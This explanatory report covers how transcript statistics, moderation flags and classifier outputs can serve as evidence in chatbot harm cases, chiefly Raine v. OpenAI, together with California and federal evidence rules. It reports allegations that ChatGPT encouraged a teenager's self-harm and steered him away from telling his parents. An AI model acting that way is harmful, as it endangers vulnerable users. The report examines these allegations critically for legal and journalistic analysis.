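The researchers also tried to identify the higher-scoring participants from language alone. Of the people their best model flagged, 34% scored 10 or more, compared with 25% of all participants, and the model missed just over half of the people who scored that high. They conclude that such predictions are too weak for screening. The model used overall word frequencies, not how they changed over time, so a measure of that change might do better, but there is no evidence of this yet.

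The study does give a reason to look for change over time. In conversations about health and mental health, ChatGPT suggested professional help to the higher-scoring participants at nearly the same rate as to the others (16.9% and 16.0%). Sehgal and colleagues point out that a person who comes back with the same trouble month after month may look ordinary in any single turn.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) comes closer on timing. It followed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks and examined changes in how well each person was functioning. But it compared those changes with engagement, which measures how people used the app, not how the chatbot's replies changed.

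### Which measures deserve the most weight

The most useful measure for a disputed transcript is probably whether the chatbot's responses to disclosures got worse. To check this, the analyst divides the disclosures into periods and calculates the response rate for each. A rise in flagged messages, such as the one the Raines' lawyers allege, shows only that a subject came up more often, not how the chatbot responded.

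The disclosures in each period have to be comparable. Suppose a chatbot consistently discourages self-harm after 90% of explicit disclosures and 50% of hints. If a user makes ten of each in the winter, the overall rate is 70%. If the same user makes ten explicit disclosures and 50 hints in the spring, the rate falls to 57%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The analyst should therefore compare explicit disclosures and hints separately. If the same version of the model is still available, the analyst can also send it the late disclosures without the earlier conversation, as a small version of the *DelusionEval* experiment.

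The list below ranks measures by how much they reveal about the chatbot's conduct and how few innocent explanations they have, not by how strongly they are linked to users' health. Raw length comes last, even though total use is the only one researchers have compared with users' well-being in trials.

| Rank | Measure | Validated against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worsening responses to disclosures | Judged behaviour; clinicians have rated individual replies and whole conversations, but not the trend | Later disclosures may be harder to recognize or answer |
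| 2 | Drift under long context | Judged behaviour, with the user's message held constant | Describes a model under test and not what happened to a particular user |
| 3 | Persistence | Judged behaviour | Differences between conversations can produce it |
| 4 | Sentiment trend | Dialogues that people labelled safe or harmful, but not the trend | A sympathetic reply can score as a dark one |
| 5 | Keyword trend | Nothing as a trend; a crisis line has compared single words with emergency calls | Follows the subject and not the quality of the replies |
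| 6 | Raw length | Users' outcomes, but only for total use and not for the length of a conversation | Long conversations can be harmless, and distress can cause them |

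## What the figures can prove in court, in the press and in a safety report

A transcript statistic can be strong evidence of how a chatbot behaved without showing anything about what the company knew, and it cannot show on its own why somebody died. Lawyers, reporters and auditors therefore have to decide which claim they want a figure to support before judging whether it is good enough.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | What it leaves open |
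|---|---|---|
| The chatbot behaved badly | How it answered disclosures, with the text of its worst replies | Whether the replies affected the user |
| The company knew | Flags scored at the time, and records of what the company did with them | Whether the flags were right, and whether acting on them would have helped |
| The behaviour caused the injury | The order of the replies and the user's later actions, read beside medical records and witnesses' accounts | What would have happened with different replies |

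The 1,275 mentions of suicide in the Raine transcript are weak evidence for all three claims. The total counts helpful and harmful mentions together, and it couldn't show what OpenAI knew unless the company was counting at the time.

### Flags as evidence of knowledge

The argument for using a raw count is strongest for moderation flags. If OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages while the Raines' son was alive, the company had 377 recorded warnings about one account, whether the transcript holds 5,000 messages or 50,000. Dividing by the total number of messages would make the warnings look rarer, but the company would have had the same access to them.

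Errors matter less when flags are used to show that a company was warned than when they are used to support a claim about conduct, because a mistaken warning is still a warning. They still matter somewhat, because a company can argue that nobody could act on an alarm that was usually false. Suppose the software wrongly flags one ordinary message in 200. An account with 10,000 ordinary messages would collect about 50 false flags, so a few dozen flags might mean nothing, but 377 would need another explanation. The user might be in danger, or might be writing a novel about suicide, which can set off the same mistake repeatedly. The count would show that the software repeatedly flagged the account, but someone would have had to read the conversations to find out why.

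All of this depends on OpenAI having scored the messages at the time. Its internal records could settle that by showing when each message was scored, what level triggered an alert, whether any system added up the flags for an account, and who saw the result.

A company can also know that its product is dangerous without knowing about a particular user. Hendrix quotes the Raines' lawyers, who infer from OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5, a later model, that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". If so, OpenAI may not have known how GPT-4o behaved in long conversations. That would weaken a claim that it hid a known danger but strengthen a claim of negligence, because negligence also covers dangers that a careful company would have found.

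In another case, OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its lawyers may have made that kind of argument harder in the Raine case. They blame the death partly on the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. People who saw the boy in person had information that ChatGPT lacked. But if OpenAI's software did score 23 of his messages above 90% at the time, jurors may ask why the signs weren't obvious to the company too.

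When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, a California judge must restrict it to the proper purpose if a party asks, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 355*. OpenAI could therefore ask the judge to tell jurors that they may use the flags to decide what the company knew, but not what caused the boy's death.

### The causal argument in Raine

The Raines' argument about cause needs four premises:

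1. ChatGPT gave their son encouragement or help, and discouraged him from turning to his family.
2. A reasonably safe chatbot would have answered differently.
3. ChatGPT's answers influenced what he did.
4. With better answers, he would probably not have died when he did.

The transcript can establish what ChatGPT wrote, and replies from other chatbots or trained counselors can help establish whether it should have written something better. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help is evidence that many replies were appropriate, but it doesn't rebut the allegations about the others.

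Influence is harder to show, but the order of messages can help. Suppose a user writes that he is about to tell his mother how he feels, the chatbot advises him to wait, and an hour later he writes that he didn't tell her. Those three messages are better evidence of influence than any percentage, though he might have changed his mind anyway.

OpenAI's main reply, in the filing that Claims Journal quotes, is that the boy described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. This matters because someone already at risk might have died without it. But it doesn't show that he would have, since most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, and an existing risk could also make someone more vulnerable to bad advice. OpenAI's lawyers also blame his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and say that he tried to get around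 ChatGPT's safeguards. In California, shared fault normally reduces the damages a defendant pays instead of defeating the claim.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". In Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's side also says that OpenAI twice changed its rules to require the model to engage in discussions of self-harm, that ChatGPT steered the boy away from telling his parents, and that the company has no explanation for the last hours of his life. The rule changes are mainly evidence of conduct and knowledge. The advice about his parents bears more directly on cause, because it may have cut him off from the help that OpenAI says he failed to get.

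The parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. A California jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and conduct normally isn't one if the same harm would have happened without it. Figures from other users could help with that question. If bad replies multiply the risk of death by R, the share of deaths among the users who received them that would not otherwise have happened is:

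share due to the replies = (R − 1) ÷ R

When R is 2, the share is half, which is why some courts have treated a doubled risk as the point where a cause becomes more likely than not. No published study appears to give a value of R for chatbots and suicide. Even a reliable value would describe a group of users, and the jury would still have to decide whether this boy was like them.

### Distress can also cause heavy use

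Comparing heavy users with light ones can give a misleading estimate of R because of reverse causation, where people in distress talk to a chatbot more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users become depressed for reasons unrelated to their chatbot, and depressed people are more likely to chat for over an hour a day. Depression would then be more common among the heavy users, even though the chatbot caused none of it.

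| | Over an hour a day | An hour or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not depressed | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Half of the heavy users are depressed, compared with 10.5% of the others, a ratio of 4.75. The chatbot caused none of the heavy users' depression, but someone who put this ratio into the formula would attribute 79% of it to the chatbot.

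Distress can lead someone to chat more while the replies deepen the distress. The Raines' son used ChatGPT more in the same months that his messages became darker, which is consistent with either effect or both.

Etienne Brisson's organization, the Human Line Project, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals, and he says only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy (Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). This seems to be weak evidence against reverse causation, because people chose to submit these accounts and a person can be unwell without asking a chatbot for therapy.

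A change that reaches every user at once would make a better test. OpenAI revised its instructions on suicide and self-harm on 12 February 2025, a date unrelated to any particular user's mood. If the revision changed ChatGPT's behaviour on a known day, OpenAI, which alone has the data, could compare how ChatGPT answered disclosures in the weeks before and after, then check whether users' later messages became more dangerous. Other product changes that week could confuse the result, but individual users' moods would be much less likely to.

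### What trials have measured

Random assignment deals with reverse causation more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults and more than 300,000 messages. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

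| Outcome (scale) | More time per day | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot also saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so the results for time are correlations. The researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which helps account for people who were already lonely, but not for those who became lonely during the month and then chatted more. If the coefficients are per minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, chatting ten more minutes a day was associated with scoring about 0.3 points higher on the four-point loneliness scale.

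The differences between voice and text come closer to measuring an effect, because the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random. But they also adjusted for time spent, which the assignment had changed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. People who chatted for the same amount of time in the two groups may not have been alike, so comparing the groups without the adjustment would test the effect of the assignment more directly.

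The trial gives reason for caution about inferring harm from labels. After the adjustment for time, the text chatbot's users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than the engaging voice's users, but an auditor who had only the labels would probably have called text safer. Classifiers marked 3.2% of the text chatbot's replies as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 14.2% of the engaging voice's. The text chatbot also gave more empathetic replies (47.4% against 42.7%). Fang and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation for some of the boundary flags: the voice chatbot may have cut people off before they finished speaking.

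The trial provides little evidence about suicide, which wasn't among its main outcomes. On average, participants were about 40 and chatted for 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while the Raines' son allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT caused the small overall fall in loneliness during the trial. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a later randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app, at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester even in the control group, but faster among people assigned to the app. This suggests that an app designed for well-being can help, but the result doesn't transfer to a four-hour conversation with a general chatbot at night.

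Studies without random assignment have produced conflicting results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Surveying users twice can help establish whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first, but a bereavement or breakup could still cause both. The researchers also changed how they asked about companionship, first asking users for one main purpose and later asking them to rate each purpose, so changes in the answers may partly reflect the new wording. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who become attached to them, cites several studies that link companionship use with more loneliness and two that found chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

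Because so little is known about outcomes, a detector's label doesn't show that a user was injured. Akpinar and colleagues warn that their detections "are not evidence of harm to any individual user", because harm depends on circumstances that the software can't detect. OpenAI could fairly cite this warning against a plaintiff who treats an 85% agreement rate as proof of injury. For the same reason, a low rate wouldn't prove that a user was unharmed.

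### How a count reaches a jury

The Raine case is in a state court, so California's Evidence Code governs what jurors may hear. No judge appears to have ruled yet on transcript analysis in a chatbot case, so how the Code applies to it is partly inference.

Jurors can't read thousands of conversations. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1523* makes an exception for such records by letting a witness testify about "the general result of the whole" when examining everything in court would waste a great deal of time. A total such as 1,275 seems to qualify. The section mentions only oral testimony, but Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that the same logic should allow written summaries.

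Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1521* says the judge must exclude a summary or copy if admitting it would be unfair, or if there is a genuine dispute about important terms of the original and justice requires exclusion. Such a dispute could arise if OpenAI's copy of a transcript includes regenerated replies that the family's copy lacks.

Under California's *Evidence Code section 356*, as published by Public.Law, if one side presents part of a conversation, the other can bring in the rest on the same subject. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes the California Supreme Court as saying the rule prevents "the use of selected aspects of a conversation" to mislead. OpenAI could use the rule to show a referral that came just before a quoted reply, and the parents could use it to show what came after a referral. The boy's geometry homework probably counts as a different subject, so the rule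 wouldn't let either side bring it in.

A paralegal can explain how a computer counted a word, but an opinion about what the count means will usually have to come from an expert. The leading case on such opinions is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, in which the California Supreme Court (2012) upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a financial expert's estimate of a small dental implant company's lost profits. The expert had compared the company with the largest in the industry. Under *Sargon*, judges must exclude an expert opinion if it is speculative, if it is based on a type of material that experts can't reasonably rely on, or if the material doesn't support it.

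An expert who compared the Raine transcript with an average dominated by coding conversations would be open to the same objection as the financial expert, and so would one who concluded from a six-to-one ratio of mentions alone that ChatGPT had caused a death. But experts with different codebooks might both testify and leave the jury to choose, because the judge's job isn't to pick the better of two reasonable methods.

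Classifiers and model judges could also face the general acceptance test. The California Supreme Court noted in *Sargon* that expert testimony based on new scientific techniques must still rest on methods that have gained general acceptance. Lawyers could argue over whether a model judge is a new scientific technique. If it is, whichever side relied on one would have a problem, because there is no agreed way to validate it.

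A judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading or unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. *Sargon* quotes an older federal opinion warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness". This objection could well apply to the 1,275 mentions, since the jury could read the most important replies instead. The case for admitting the flags is stronger if OpenAI scored them at the time, because the number of warnings is itself relevant.

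Chatbot cases in federal courts, such as the Florida State University suit, come under similar rules.

| Question for the judge | California | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| May a witness summarize a long record? | Section 1523 allows oral testimony about the general result | Rule 1006 allows a summary as evidence if the other side can examine the originals |
| May lawyers show a chart only to explain testimony? | The judge decides case by case | Rule 107 allows it, but the chart isn't evidence and normally stays out of the jury room |
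| May the other side add context? | Section 356 | Rule 106 |
| Is the expert's method sound? | Sections 801 and 802, and *Sargon* | Rule 702, under which the side offering the expert must show that it probably is |
| Would the evidence mislead more than it helps? | Section 352 | Rule 403 |

### AI output without an expert

An expert who relies on a model judge has to defend its reliability under Rule 702. The law is less clear when a witness with no expertise runs the program and reports its answer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover that second case.

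After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule for now, but it revised the draft for further study. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how an AI system reliably produced its output, and the other side would have to receive notice. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would probably cover a moderation classifier or a model judge, but not a plain word search.

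Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by the autumn officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. Even if adopted, a federal rule wouldn't bind the California court.

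Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes a different solution from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The proposal probably wouldn't keep out ChatGPT's replies to the Raines' son, because his parents offer them to show what it told him, not to prove that what it said was true. It could keep out a model judge's statement that a reply "encourages self-harm", because the side presenting that statement wants the jury to believe it.

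### California's yearly count of referrals

Safety reports usually make claims about a product, not about one user's injury, so they need figures from many users. California will soon require one such figure under its companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect at the start of 2026. Rodrigo notes that the law calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and as enacted it requires them yearly from 1 July 2027. Each company must state how many crisis referrals its chatbot issued in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

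The reports will be a useful public record, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. In this invented example, the total rises from 6,000 to 9,000 for three different reasons.

| | Disclosures | Share that get a referral | Correct referrals | False alarms | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| More distress | 16,000 | 50% | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
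| Better detection | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| More false alarms | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |

The total number of hotline referrals could rise because the company gained users or because its chatbot began repeating the hotline number in every reply. A fall could mean that fewer users were in distress or that the chatbot had begun to ignore them. Reporters should be wary of ranking companies by this number. A company could make it interpretable by adding its number of users, an estimate of how many disclosures it missed, and the share of a random sample of referrals that reviewers judged appropriate.

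### What a published figure should disclose

No judge screens newspaper articles for misleading numbers, so readers depend on what the writer discloses. The table shows what readers would need to know to evaluate the figure of 74 suicide warnings in the Washington Post's headline about the Raine transcript.

| Disclosure | For the 74 warnings |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the log | Whether the reporters had the messages or only the lawyers' analysis |
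| What is missing | Whether the copy includes deleted chats, temporary chats and discarded replies |
| Definition | Whether any mention of a hotline counts as a warning |
| Denominator | How many disclosures he made in the same months |
| Error rate | How many of the warnings a second reader confirmed, and how many that reader found had been missed |
| Comparison | How often ChatGPT helped or encouraged him in the same period |

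A headline can't hold all of this, but it can attribute the figure and admit the most important gap:

*ChatGPT gave teen 74 hotline warnings, family lawyers' analysis shows; times it failed to warn him not public*

The first paragraph could then give the dates, December 2024 to April 2025, and explain that a reply might contain both a warning and harmful advice. The Post's count of 243 mentions of "hanging" can go further down, next to a few of the replies they come from.
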